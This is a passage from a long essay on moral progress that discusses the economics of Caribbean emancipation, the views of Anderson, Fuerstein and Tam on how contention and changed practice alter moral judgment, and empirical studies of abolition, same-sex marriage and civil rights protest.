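Sugar output also fell for reasons other than emancipation. Jamaica had exported about 200,000 fewer hogsheads of sugar in the ten years ending in 1830, before emancipation, than in an earlier decade. The enslaved population of eleven British colonies had fallen by about 60,000 in twelve years, which suggests that the old level of output depended on a system that killed workers faster than they could be replaced. In 1846, Britain began to remove the tariffs that had protected its colonies from competition with slave-grown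 sugar from Cuba and Brazil.

Antigua is a useful comparison because it skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834. *Antigua and the Antiguans*, an account from the period, reports that planters saved money as a result. They had been feeding a whole population, of whom perhaps a third did field work, and now paid only for the labour they needed. Sugar output held up in both Antigua and Barbados, where planters owned nearly all the good land and people who left one plantation had little choice but to work on another. In Jamaica, freed people could find land of their own. Sugar output therefore held up best where freed people had the fewest alternatives. Abolitionists could cite the results in Antigua and Barbados as proof that free labour was efficient, but output is a poor measure of whether freedom was a success for the people freed.

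American cotton production shows the same flaw in a case where output rose. By the end of the 1870s the South was growing more cotton than before the Civil War, so someone who judged by output alone would have to call the American settlement a success, despite the sharecroppers' debts.

The results of emancipation were not entirely good by freed people's own standards either. In much of the Caribbean they did not become the independent farmers many had hoped to be, and those who stayed on the plantations often earned little more than before. These results are a good reason to criticise the terms on which they became free and the laws that kept land and votes from them, but they give no support to slavery.

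In her Lindley lecture, as Fuerstein reports it, Anderson concludes that wages proved enough to get people to work productively. Industrial growth also made prosperity less dependent on plantation labour. Once people saw this, they could recognise the supposed laziness of enslaved workers as an effect of slavery. The Jamaican evidence supports her view of the workers' character, if we count the work people did on their own land. It gives weaker support to her view of the plantations, because many of them declined.

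Emancipation was relevant to whether slavery was wrong because it tested the claims of slavery's defenders that Black people were unfit for freedom and that everyone would be worse off without slavery. One might object that slavery would still have been wrong if sugar production had collapsed everywhere, and that a philosopher could have known this in advance. Anderson agrees that slavery's economic inferiority would not by itself make it morally inferior. Emancipation also could not determine how much a fall in exports mattered compared with a family's freedom to choose its work. People had to judge that for themselves, and for decades the planters' judgment counted for most in Jamaica because they made its laws.

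### Why agreement often comes after the change

Anderson treats experiments in living mainly as tests of beliefs about consequences. Fuerstein thinks they also change the emotions of the people who judge them. He starts from cases in which practice changed before opinion did. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated schools were unconstitutional, and white opposition diminished only over many years. Laws on equal opportunity for women at work came into force while sexism was still widespread. In both cases reformers had failed to persuade a large part of the public. They then used what power they had to change the practice, and more people agreed afterwards.

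This order is awkward for deliberative democrats, who hold that citizens should make political decisions through an inclusive exchange of reasons. Fuerstein accepts that argument is necessary, but thinks it tends to favour existing arrangements. People need emotions to recognise what matters to others, and those emotions depend on how they usually interact with those people. Dewey said that if a foreseen result aroused no feeling, it would affect conduct no more than "the mathematical speculations of a disembodied angel". Under slavery, white people knew Black people mostly through degrading relationships, and the contempt they learned there affected how they heard arguments against slavery. Fuerstein thinks something similar happens with taxation. Rich people who seldom meet poor people find it easier to believe the poor are lazy, and so oppose redistribution. That opposition helps to keep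 the two groups apart.

If he is right, imagining a better arrangement is not enough, because people imagine it with the feelings they already have, and changing those feelings takes different relationships. Fuerstein cites research in which friendships between members of different groups reduced anxiety and hostility, and integrated schools reduced bias among children. New practices can make people's picture of others more accurate and lead them to give other people's concerns more weight.

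In practice, he thinks, a group becomes frustrated and talks about why, wins some allies, and then uses the courts, legislation or local influence to change something. The change may begin in one workplace or classroom. People then argue about the results, drawing on new experience. The British campaign for a living wage followed a similar course. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes how faith groups and local activists began the campaign, some private and public employers adopted the living wage, and political parties eventually supported it.

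Fuerstein raises a serious difficulty for his own account. If institutions shape people's moral feelings, a movement for even harsher segregation might also have made people approve of its results. He answers that in a democracy, people harmed by a bad change can usually recognise the harm, organise and get the change reversed. A good change lets people get to know those they had misjudged, which weakens their mistaken objections. To critics who call this process manipulation, he replies that existing institutions already shape everyone's feelings, and that a new practice will last only if it survives open criticism. These answers depend on the victims being able to vote, speak and organise safely, and freed people in Jamaica could do little of this. Even in a democracy, a small minority may recognise an injustice for generations without being able to end it.

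Fuerstein developed these ideas in his book *Experiments in Living Together* (2024). The Public Philosophy Network's *Author Meets Critics* describes it as an account of how democracy helped change American attitudes to race, gender and sexual orientation over seventy years. The book is also a reply to people who take the recent rise of populism as evidence that citizens are too ignorant or irrational to govern themselves well.

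### Same-sex marriage as a test case

Fuerstein's main example is same-sex marriage. Opponents predicted serious harm to families, and he cites evidence gathered by the American Psychological Association that this did not happen. He also thinks that legal recognition let gay couples live more openly as families. Neighbours who met them at school events or in the park, knowing they were gay, came to understand better what marriage meant to these couples.

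*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) compares the trend in antigay bias in each American state before and after legalisation, using the fact that states legalised same-sex marriage at different times. It draws on responses from about a million people who had taken online tests of bias and whose location was known. Explicit bias is what people report about their feelings. Researchers usually infer implicit bias from how quickly people sort words and pictures, for instance when one key stands for both "gay" and "good".

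Bias was already falling before the states acted. Afterwards it fell about twice as fast, according to Courthouse News. In the fifteen states that had not legalised same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court required it nationwide in June 2015, bias rose immediately after the ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suggested in comments published by McGill University (2019) that support in those states had perhaps not yet reached a tipping point. He also thought that laws and attitudes might have changed each other.

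Fuerstein would expect the faster decline, but bias was already falling before legalisation, so legalisation cannot have started the change. The increase in the other fifteen states suggests that acting before people agree can also provoke resistance. Courts had introduced same-sex marriage in many of the states where bias fell faster, so the explanation cannot be simply that people accept changes they have chosen and resent those that judges impose. The study did not measure whether people had made gay friends or met more gay families. Its respondents also chose to take the tests, and may not have been typical of their states.

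For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck first ran an experiment before the ruling. Participants who read that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage thought other Americans were more supportive of it, and became somewhat more supportive themselves. The researchers then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling. After it, these people thought the public was more supportive, but their own opinions had not changed.

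This suggests that a law can quickly change what people think others believe, and this may affect how they treat a gay couple next door even if they still disapprove of the marriage. It does not refute Fuerstein, since he expects relationships to change feelings over years, and Tankard and Paluck followed people for a much shorter time. But a faster decline in bias soon after legalisation could be due mostly to people adjusting to a new public norm rather than to friendship.

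In Gallup's polls, 27 per cent of Americans thought in 1996 that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. The figure was 42 per cent in May 2004, when Massachusetts became the first state to allow them, and 60 per cent in May 2015, just before the national ruling. Massachusetts therefore acted before most Americans supported the change, as Fuerstein's account would suggest, but most did by the time it became national.

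Support for same-sex marriage reached 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then slipped to 68 per cent by May 2025. Among Republicans it fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025, while it stood at 88 per cent among Democrats. Same-sex couples could marry in every state throughout this period, so greater familiarity did not prevent the Republican decline, which party politics may have caused. This is the clearest evidence against a strong reading of Fuerstein, on which good changes gain lasting approval once people have lived with them. However, he claims only a tendency, and the overall majority has remained large. The tendency may take generations to appear, which makes his claim hard to test.

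### The limits of social experiments

In a drug trial, researchers usually decide by chance who receives the drug, so that the groups differ in nothing else that matters. Nobody assigned emancipation to islands or marriage laws to states by chance. Antigua differed from Jamaica in how much land was available, and states that legalised same-sex marriage early already tended to be more liberal. Comparing a state with its own past, as Ofosu and colleagues did, removes some of these differences, but other things were changing at the same time. For example, more gay people were coming out to their relatives, and younger Americans were more accepting than their grandparents.

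A social experiment also has no agreed start or end. The Westminster Review counted the years of free labour from the end of apprenticeship. Counting from 1834 would have included four years in which most people still had to work unpaid. A study of American opinion on same-sex marriage would have found growing acceptance in both parties if it had stopped in 2022, but a widening gap between them if it had continued to 2025.

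The most serious limit of such tests is that many losses are permanent. The firm in the earlier example could drop its rota after two bad months, but apprentices could not get back the years they spent working for their former owners, and nothing could bring Damon back. Slower change is not necessarily safer, because the old norm continues to harm people while reformers wait for evidence. Most Latin American countries chose gradual emancipation to win the cooperation of slave owners. In her interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson objects that this spared the owners sudden bankruptcy by making enslaved people work without pay for decades longer.

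## Why power distorts moral judgment and how resistance corrects it

The legislators who wrote Latin America's gradual emancipation laws accepted that slavery should end, yet they made enslaved people bear much of the cost of ending it. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) traces such errors to the power some people hold over others, and she makes a similar case in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2016). She argues that people who can impose a norm tend to misjudge it, and that careful reasoning often fails to correct the mistake. Contention can correct it, by which she means making claims against a norm through action that disrupts its normal working, such as strikes, boycotts, flight and mass protest.

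### How power distorts judgment

Dewey observed in 1932 that people in authority find it very hard to distinguish what they want from what is right as long as they can enforce their demands. Anderson builds on this remark. Agnes Tam describes the mechanism in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, a partly critical study of Anderson's theory. When a moral belief gets in the way of something people want, they distort the facts or the principle until the obligation seems weaker or no longer seems to apply, often without noticing.

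Everyone does this sometimes, but most people soon meet someone who objects. An employee who convinces herself that a colleague is happy to do her share of the work will hear otherwise within the week. The managers in the example of the night messages, by contrast, took steady replies as agreement until people refused to answer. Obedience is evidence of consent only when people can safely disobey. A slaveholder who saw people go out to the fields every morning could also conclude that they accepted their position, although the threat of flogging explained their attendance just as well.

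People also hide things from those who have power over them. *Interview by Simon Cushing* (Anderson, 2014) discusses Lewis Powell, a US Supreme Court justice who told a trusted clerk during a gay rights case that he did not know any gay people. The clerk was gay and had never told him.

*Ivory Towers and Concrete Flowers* (2025), an article on philosophers and activism, cites research by Diana Mutz which suggests that this kind of isolation is common. Mutz found that people talk less often with those who disagree with them as their income and education rise. Members of marginalised groups have these conversations most often, since they cannot avoid other people's opinions. Even when an objection reaches the powerful, they may give it little weight. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when listeners give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice against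 her race, sex or class.

### Why argument left slaveholders unmoved

Defenders of slavery wrote many volumes claiming that enslaved people were better off than the "wage slaves" of the North. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that these defenders described slaves as content and well treated, and said a master would not turn them out when the price of cotton fell. The institute lists George Fitzhugh as one writer who argued this way. Many slaveholders seem to have believed these claims. White abolitionists tried to change their minds with methods that moral philosophers still use, but Anderson concludes that these methods largely failed.

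The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. Slaveholders could accept it, because the dispute was about how it applied. A father who hated school as a boy can make his son go without thinking he is breaking the rule, because he believes school is good for children. A slaveholder who believed that Black people needed a master could likewise say that he treated his slaves as he would want to be treated if he had the same needs. The principle that all human beings are equal before God had the same weakness, because a slaveholder could put off that equality until the next world.

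Asking the slaveholder to imagine himself in the slave's place did no better, because he brought his beliefs about Black people to the exercise. He could picture a proud gentleman in chains and dismiss the picture as irrelevant to people he thought quite different, or he could picture the contented slave he believed in and find nothing to object to.

Reflective equilibrium did not settle the dispute over slavery either. White abolitionists and slaveholders shared many premises about authority, the Bible and race, and those premises did not clearly favour abolition. A slaveholder could therefore make his beliefs consistent and still keep his slaves.

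False beliefs about Black people contributed to all three failures, but the methods were also at fault. A slaveholder who reasons alone has no reason to doubt a belief that suits him, and the people who could refute it work under his overseer. Anderson would agree that false beliefs were much of the problem. *A Epistemologia da Justiça*, the Portuguese translation of her 2020 article, argues that opponents in debates about justice often share moral principles but disagree about facts, and that motivated reasoning and ideology keep false claims in circulation.

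Her evidence comes mainly from one country, and from the people who had the most to lose by being persuaded. So it does not show that argument failed with northerners who owned no slaves, some of whom became abolitionists.

Arguing politely can even do harm. In *Deliberation and Emancipation*, Yaure draws on the Black abolitionists Frederick Douglass and Martin Delany to show that people who want to undermine an oppressive ideology can defeat their own purpose by being reasonable towards it. For example, a man who patiently debates whether he is fit for freedom may leave his audience thinking the question has two respectable sides.

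### A sincere reformer's mistake

Slaveholders had an obvious interest in believing that slavery was acceptable, but the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet sincerely opposed it and published a book on the subject in 1781. He believed that slavery and the unequal treatment of women both violated universal human rights. He wanted women to have the vote and every other right immediately, but for enslaved people he proposed a schedule so slow that most of those born into slavery in his day would have waited decades for their freedom.

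He reached this result without changing his principle. According to Tam, he predicted that people freed suddenly would form mobs and take revenge, that the plantations would fail, and that civilisation in the colonies would break down. The host of the Prindle interview stresses his fears for the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes, while Tam says he did not defend delay on economic grounds. On both accounts, he objected to immediate freedom because of consequences he had imagined.

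Anderson takes the contrast with women as a sign of bias. The contrast alone is weak evidence, because he could reasonably have thought slavery more likely to end violently than the subjection of women. His choice of teachers is harder to defend. He accused the masters of rape, robbery and sadistic murder, yet expected them to teach their former slaves to use freedom responsibly. He feared violence from the enslaved more than from the masters who had abused them. Anderson attributes this to his being more privileged than the people he was writing about, and cut off from them. He could not avoid talking to women in Paris, but he could plan the lives of enslaved people without having to respond to any of them.

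### How resistance corrects the error

First, resistance provides evidence that is missing when people obey. Anderson points out that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to become slaves. This counts heavily against the claim that slaves were better off than free workers. Those who stayed may have been content or afraid, so their staying proves little, but nobody risks recapture and punishment to escape a life she prefers.

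Enslaved people also walked off plantations without a pass, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. Anderson regards every such act as a declaration that the person does not accept the regime. That is probably too strong for killing pigs, since a hungry person might steal one under any regime. The escapes are much better evidence, and so is large-scale organised protest. Anderson says that one or two people who dislike a norm may be unusual, but that when hundreds of thousands organise against it, their protest is strong evidence that people cannot will the norm together. On her contractualist view, whether people can will a norm together bears directly on whether it is right.

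Slaveholders also refused to accept abolition, so refusal alone does not show which side is right. Anderson grants in the 2014 interview that social movements are not inherently progressive, and that harmful ones can use the same tactics. She looks at whether a movement challenges the powerful, because their judgments are the most likely to have gone uncorrected.

The powerful can know that people object and still do nothing, so the objection has to have consequences for them. Anderson says that southern officials who defended segregation were glad to sit and talk forever. In the Montgomery bus boycott, Black residents stopped riding the Alabama city's segregated buses, and protesters elsewhere blocked traffic and filled the streets. These actions gave the authorities a reason to find out what the protesters wanted and what they would settle for. In a passage Tam quotes, Anderson writes that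 the powerful won't really listen "until they no longer have the power to routinely enforce their desires".

Disruption had brought smaller gains under slavery. As Tam recounts, enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters, and the unrest forced officials to look at what the masters were doing. In response, officials granted some rights, including free Saturday afternoons and the right to make formal complaints about abuse. These concessions were small, and officials may have wanted quiet more than justice, but a right to complain requires somebody to hear the complaint.

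Contention also changes the question the powerful have to answer. Condorcet asked what would be best for the slaves, and answered for them. When a woman tells her master that he has no right to sell her children, he has to give her his reason, and she can reply that it is a bad one. Philosophers describe this as a move from the third person to the second, from speculating about people to being accountable to them. Anderson argues that democratic moral inquiry requires the powerless to be able to make claims which the powerful "cannot ignore or dismiss but must address in their own terms". Few enslaved people could safely speak to a master like that, so accountability depends on disruption or outside protection.

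Finally, by taking part in the struggle, oppressed people disprove claims about their abilities. Enslaved people who freed themselves and fought as soldiers made it hard to maintain that they were helpless. Black abolitionists also corrected their white allies, who tended to think that slavery was wrong because it was cruel and caused poverty, and that white people's duty was to pity and protect its victims. Black abolitionists answered that they were owed dignity and full legal and political rights, which even a kind master would have denied them.

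It may seem unjust to expect people to prove their worth before they get rights that everyone should have, and some people, such as the very young or the very ill, cannot prove it by their actions. Anderson can reply that courage in war refuted an excuse for denying people a right to freedom that they already had. But she would have to concede that those who cannot act for themselves need others to speak for them, and her theory offers less guidance on how to correct the biases of these spokesmen.

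### The comparison with blinded trials

In a double-blind drug trial, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Neither the patients nor the researchers know who got which. Without this precaution, hopeful patients report feeling better and hopeful researchers see improvement. Blinding removes one known cause of error, which gives people better reason to trust the result. It does not reveal whether the drug works, and even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer.

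Anderson makes the same limited claim for contention and for including the people a norm affects. Both counteract the known tendency of the powerful to assume that arrangements which suit them suit everyone. She thinks conclusions deserve more confidence when people reach them with these safeguards, though the conclusions may still be false. The comparison also helps with Anderson's question of how to recognise moral progress without assuming that present beliefs are correct. A statistician can tell that a trial was badly blinded before she knows whether the drug works. Similarly, someone can see that slaveholders wrote the laws on slavery, and that enslaved people could not testify against them, before deciding whether slavery was wrong.

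Blinding keeps information from people who might misuse it, whereas contention forces information on people who would rather not have it. The protesters are not blinded either, and they have their own interests. Contention is closer to a court hearing in which the second party finally gets a lawyer. It corrects for having heard only one side, but the new side may exaggerate, and somebody still has to weigh both sides' claims.

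### Movements as moral inquirers

Anderson thinks movements chiefly correct the mistakes of the powerful. Moody-Adams thinks they also make discoveries, through what she calls "engaged moral inquiry". One discovery is that injustice is a phenomenon of its own, more than the absence of justice, and that understanding it requires looking closely at what it is like to suffer it. Someone who started from a definition of justice and looked for departures from it would miss injustices that nobody had yet named, and Moody-Adams counts naming them as part of a movement's work.

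Her main example of what movements have taught is an idea she calls humane regard, which combines compassion for people's suffering with respect for them as independent agents. In the dispute among the abolitionists, for example, white abolitionists who offered pity and protection had compassion for enslaved people but not enough respect for them. She argues that none of the familiar moral theories fully accounts for humane regard.

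Moody-Adams also describes a division of labour within social movements. Some members march, strike or refuse to buy, and accept the losses that follow. Writers, artists and religious thinkers criticise the society, and leaders come to represent the movement's aims. Together they have to convince the public that a condition is unjust, that a reasonable remedy exists, and that people could bring it about. The work is slow partly because it is hard to coordinate.

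The philosopher Bas van der Vossen has argued that political philosophers should keep out of activism, since people who spend their time among allies become more certain of their views and worse at seeing the flaws in them. *Ivory Towers and Concrete Flowers* answers that this applies best to party factions that aim to win. Parents of disabled children who campaign for better schooling may vote for different parties, and they need an accurate account of the problem because a false one won't help their children. Philosophers are mostly white, male and middle class, and keeping out of politics leaves them among people much like themselves. The article admits that movements can become echo chambers too. It makes a good case for listening to movements, but a weaker one for treating their claims as knowledge before anyone has checked them.

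### When people already know the norm is wrong

Tam accepts that power distorts judgment, but doubts that this explains Anderson's example of the British campaign against the slave trade. The campaign began in 1787, when Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded a society to abolish the trade, and succeeded in 1807, when Parliament outlawed the trade. Most of the people who signed the petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. The former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano belonged to a group called the Sons of Africa and wrote influential books, but Black abolitionists were a small minority. Tam concludes that the campaign was not democratic in Anderson's sense, because the enslaved did not have an equal part in it.

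She also argues that it did not mainly correct a moral mistake. In her view, Britons had long known that slavery was evil, and the slave trade's defenders in Parliament avoided the moral question and talked about the economy. A social norm kept the public quiet. Tam draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of such norms, in which members of a group jointly commit to acting in a certain way and owe it to one another to do so. People wear black to a funeral because that is what "we" do, whatever they think of black. In the same way, Britons took pride in prosperity, trade and the security of property, so attacking the slave trade counted as disloyal.

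The abolitionists succeeded, on this account, by arguing as Britons to other Britons about what Britain stood for, which Tam calls "We"-reasoning. Both sides claimed to defend British freedom, but the slave trade's defenders meant freedom to buy and sell, while the abolitionists meant freedom from arbitrary power. When Sharp brought a case about whether a slave owner could send a fugitive back to the colonies, the public took Lord Mansfield's judgment to mean that English law did not allow one person to own another. Slavery then looked like a colonial corruption of English tradition.

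Anderson is persuasive about how the campaigners spoke, but less so about what the public already knew. She quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that "the whole nation" had once agreed that Black people might be property, and that even the keenest friends of English liberty had not questioned whether this was just. If Bisset was right, many Britons did have a moral mistake to correct. Her example of John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later repented, is also uncertain. Newton published his account of the trade in 1788, after the movement had begun, but some historians think he had changed his mind earlier and had not dared to say so until then.

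The results of the campaign also give Anderson some support. Cugoano wanted to abolish slavery itself, which put him on the fringe of a movement trying to end the slave trade. Slavery continued in the British colonies for another generation, and apprenticeship followed it. An appeal to national honour could succeed without giving the enslaved what they had asked for, because they were not part of the "we". Tam concedes that if nobody in a group sees the wrong, or nobody dares to mention it, "We"-reasoning cannot begin. She thinks moral progress needs both kinds of reasoning.

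### Does pressure change belief?

A shopkeeper who starts serving Black customers because a boycott is ruining him may still think segregation is right. Critics can therefore object that contention forces people to give in without teaching them anything. Some of Anderson's own evidence fits this objection, since northern companies pressed the southern branches of their department stores to desegregate partly because the publicity was bad for business.

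Losing money makes it harder for people to ignore the reasons that already exist for thinking segregation wrong, though Anderson does not claim that the loss is itself such a reason. A shopkeeper who can no longer enforce the old rule also has less need for the beliefs that excused it. He begins to deal with his customers on different terms, which Fuerstein would expect to change the shopkeeper's feelings over time. Protest also reaches people who have no trade to lose, such as the television audiences who watched police attack demonstrators. Those who changed their minds did so because of what they saw.

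People may also follow a norm they privately reject because others expect them to. Tam cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on restaurants and hotels in the segregated South that would have earned more by serving everyone but turned Black customers away because other white people expected it. Some later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which made all such businesses stop at once. Their owners needed a change in what others expected of them more than a better argument. Anderson agrees that shared norms can survive widespread private dissent, so persuading individuals one by one may not change a norm.

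But forced change is easily reversed when people's beliefs don't change with it. After the Civil War, many white southerners accepted Black people voting and holding office only while the federal government forced them to, and they took those rights away when it stopped. Pressure can also make people more resistant. Anderson (2022), in *Can We Talk?*, observes that people who hear every concern as an attack on their own group refuse to look at the facts so as to avoid shame and blame. She still thinks blame is sometimes justified, but looks for ways to raise moral concerns so that frightened or defensive people could come to share them. Here she moves closer to Kitcher, who trusts conversation more than she does.

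The gay rights movement found one such way when it encouraged people to come out. Anderson explains in the 2014 interview that they told relatives, neighbours and colleagues who already knew and trusted them. Powell's clerk could have come out to him too, but it would have been a risk because Powell had power over his career.

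## Evidence on whether protest or argument changes moral norms

Whether contention changes beliefs as well as behaviour is partly a question for historians and social scientists. Their evidence bears on three claims: that protest changes policy, that protest changes moral belief, and that argument alone changes neither. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, people can give in to a boycott without changing their minds, or become convinced that a practice is wrong and still carry on with it. Anderson says only that argument often fails to move people with power. Several experiments have tested the stronger claim that argument alone achieves nothing, which is easier to test.

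### Petitions, sugar and revolt in British abolition

The British campaign against the slave trade used almost every method at once, so it is hard to tell which worked. Parliament received about a hundred petitions in 1788, the year after Clarkson and his allies founded their society, and 519 in 1792. The 1792 petitions carried roughly 390,000 signatures, many from people who had no vote. The House of Commons responded by voting to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords postponed the question. War with revolutionary France began the next year, popular movements came under suspicion, and the campaign stalled for more than a decade.

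Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s. Women and others without a vote could take part in this boycott. Nobody can isolate its economic effect, because the revolution in Saint-Domingue was cutting the sugar supply and raising prices at the same time. In *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) draw on the antislavery campaign to advise opponents of animal farming to concentrate on changing institutions. They recommend using a boycott mainly to support a political campaign, and focusing it on a specific symbol such as sugar.

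Public pressure at its height failed to get a law against the slave trade through the Lords, and abolition passed later, when it also suited a government at war. In 1806 Parliament stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which ended a large part of the trade and which backers could present as a blow against France. The general ban followed in 1807 without petitions on the scale of 1792. Mass petitioning was therefore not the immediate cause of abolition, but the earlier petitions may still have mattered, since they had shown politicians that many voters and non-voters hated the trade.

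The campaign against slavery itself ended differently. Shortly after Christmas 1831, a strike for wages in Jamaica, led by the enslaved Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, became a revolt of tens of thousands of people. The rebels burned many estates and killed about fourteen white people. The authorities killed some five hundred people in return, more than half by execution, including Sharpe, whom they hanged. White colonists wrecked the missionaries' chapels, and missionaries came to Britain to tell audiences what had happened. In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions to end slavery, with well over a million signatures, and passed the Emancipation Act that summer.

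Given the timing, the revolt probably hastened emancipation by showing that keeping slavery would mean more deaths and expense. But the Reform Act of 1832 had also changed who sat in the Commons and weakened the planters' allies there. The revolt, the petitions and the new Parliament all came within twenty months, and their separate effects are hard to measure without a comparable case in which only one of them happened.

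### How historians weigh ideas, interests and revolt

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown distinguishes holding a moral view from acting on it. By the 1780s, and perhaps earlier, many Britons who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. He compares them with people today who know that the meat industry is cruel and eat meat anyway. In his account, the American Revolution made slavery a political issue. American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. An evil that nearly everyone with power had preferred not to mention became a useful accusation, though little changed for some years.

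If Brown is right, moral conviction was necessary but not enough to produce a movement. He points out that nobody can use slavery to shame an opponent unless both sides see something shameful in it. He also gives changing ideas more credit than he did in his book *Moral Capital*. One old defence of slavery held that slaves were captives from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. Critics in the later eighteenth century made this look ridiculous, and their arguments removed a justification that people had relied on.

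Economic interest explains less of British abolition than many people assume. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined in value. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was valuable and growing when Parliament ended it, and his later work gives mass petitioning much of the credit for abolition. Brown agrees that the movement arose when the trade was at its height, but he told 80,000 Hours that ideals could not end slavery until abolition came to seem "useful and beneficial to really important people". That benefit could be personal rather than financial. Clarkson, for example, was in his twenties and wanted to make his name. Brown thinks nearly every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered to him at least as much as abolition, but he does not take this as evidence that they were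 insincere.

Neta Crawford gives argument a larger role. In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), she maintains that ethical arguments helped end slavery and colonial rule by making practices that had seemed normal look illegitimate, so their defenders had to justify them. Her view and Brown's are compatible if they concern different stages, since arguments can make a practice embarrassing long before anyone has a strong enough reason to end it.

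Brown regards slave revolts as expressions of antislavery belief, and finds it remarkable that any happened given the terror slaveholders used. He also observes that the British abolitionists took no real interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. This lack of interest supports Tam's view that the campaign was not democratic in Anderson's sense, even though revolt put pressure on Britain as Anderson would expect.

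### Did civil rights protests change white opinion?

Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, tested whether the protests of the early 1960s had a lasting effect on white opinion. He compared counties where the *New York Times* had reported a civil rights protest between 1960 and 1965 with those where it had not, using county averages of white people's answers to surveys from 2006 to 2011 with more than 150,000 respondents. White people in the protest counties expressed less racial resentment, and more of them were Democrats and supported affirmative action, the policy of favouring disadvantaged groups in hiring and college admissions. The difference on affirmative action was about two percentage points, after he allowed for each county's population, income, racial make-up, urban share and earlier voting.

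Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, reanalysed Mazumder's data and found two problems. First, the *Times* had missed many protests. In the spring of 1960, Black protesters held sit-ins in 64 southern counties, and for 20 of these the paper reported no civil rights protest of any kind. The more serious problem was that Mazumder had left out college education. Students led much of the movement, and college graduates tend to be more liberal about race, so a university town might have had both a protest in 1960 and liberal white residents in 2010 without one causing the other. They estimated that the chance of a reported protest was 6 per cent in a county with 100 students and 62 per cent in a county with 25,000.

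After adjustment for education and some other characteristics, the effect on support for affirmative action fell to about one point, too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was not statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations of three protest measures with three opinion measures. The exception was that white people expressed less racial resentment where there had been more protests.

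The protests may still have changed white opinion. Biggs and colleagues ran 486 versions of their analysis of affirmative action, and the estimated effect was small but positive in all of them. Millions of people also saw police attack demonstrators on television, including people in counties that never had a protest. If the broadcasts changed opinion everywhere, a comparison between counties would miss that change. Mazumder's finding is therefore weak evidence of a lasting local effect, and neither study can show how far the movement changed the country as a whole.

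### Nonviolent protest, riots and votes

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied how people voted, which is easier to measure than what they believed. His theory is that a minority with little power can still influence what the news covers, and that its tactics affect the kind of coverage it gets. Civil rights organisers often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. Reporters wrote about rights when police or mobs attacked peaceful marchers, and about order when protesters were violent.

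Omar Wasow compared American counties in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a Black-led protest with at least ten participants or arrests had taken place within a hundred miles in the previous two years. Nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. In mostly white counties, violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

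Riots might have broken out in places where white voters were already turning to the Republicans. To allow for this, Wasow used the weather in April 1968, when there were violent protests in 137 places after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people at home, and it falls on a city regardless of its politics. If places that stayed dry that week later voted more Republican than places that had rain, the riots are a likely reason. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, he estimated a Democratic loss of 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there were few protests, had no such relationship with the vote.

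Wasow's simpler comparisons for the same month, which do not use rainfall, put the loss below two points, so its size is uncertain. Even a loss of about two points could have mattered. He simulated the 1968 election ten thousand times without the assassination and the violence that followed it, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

These results support the claim that protest affects policy, since Lyndon Johnson and Nixon had different programmes, but they are weaker evidence about moral belief. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. People don't usually acquire and lose a moral conviction within months, so the polls probably measured how much attention people were paying to civil rights. A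 segregationist alarmed by the marches could have given the same answer as a supporter.

The 1992 Los Angeles riot seems at first to contradict Wasow. It began after a jury acquitted four white police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, and 54 people died. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on school funding in June 1990 with votes on a similar measure in June 1992, a month after the riot. They subtracted the change in support for university funding, which voters did not associate with the rioters' grievances, from the change in support for school funding. After this adjustment, support for public schools rose by about five points in the Los Angeles basin, with increases of roughly three points among white voters and seven among Black voters.

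The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire?* (2018) reports that support for education spending rose most in the areas closest to the riot and did not rise in the rest of California. Unprecedented numbers of people, especially Black residents, registered to vote immediately afterwards, mostly as Democrats. Surveys already under way at the time found no change in Black residents' views on education spending, and had too few suitable white respondents to show whether theirs had changed. The riot seems to have affected the result mainly by bringing out voters who already wanted better schools.

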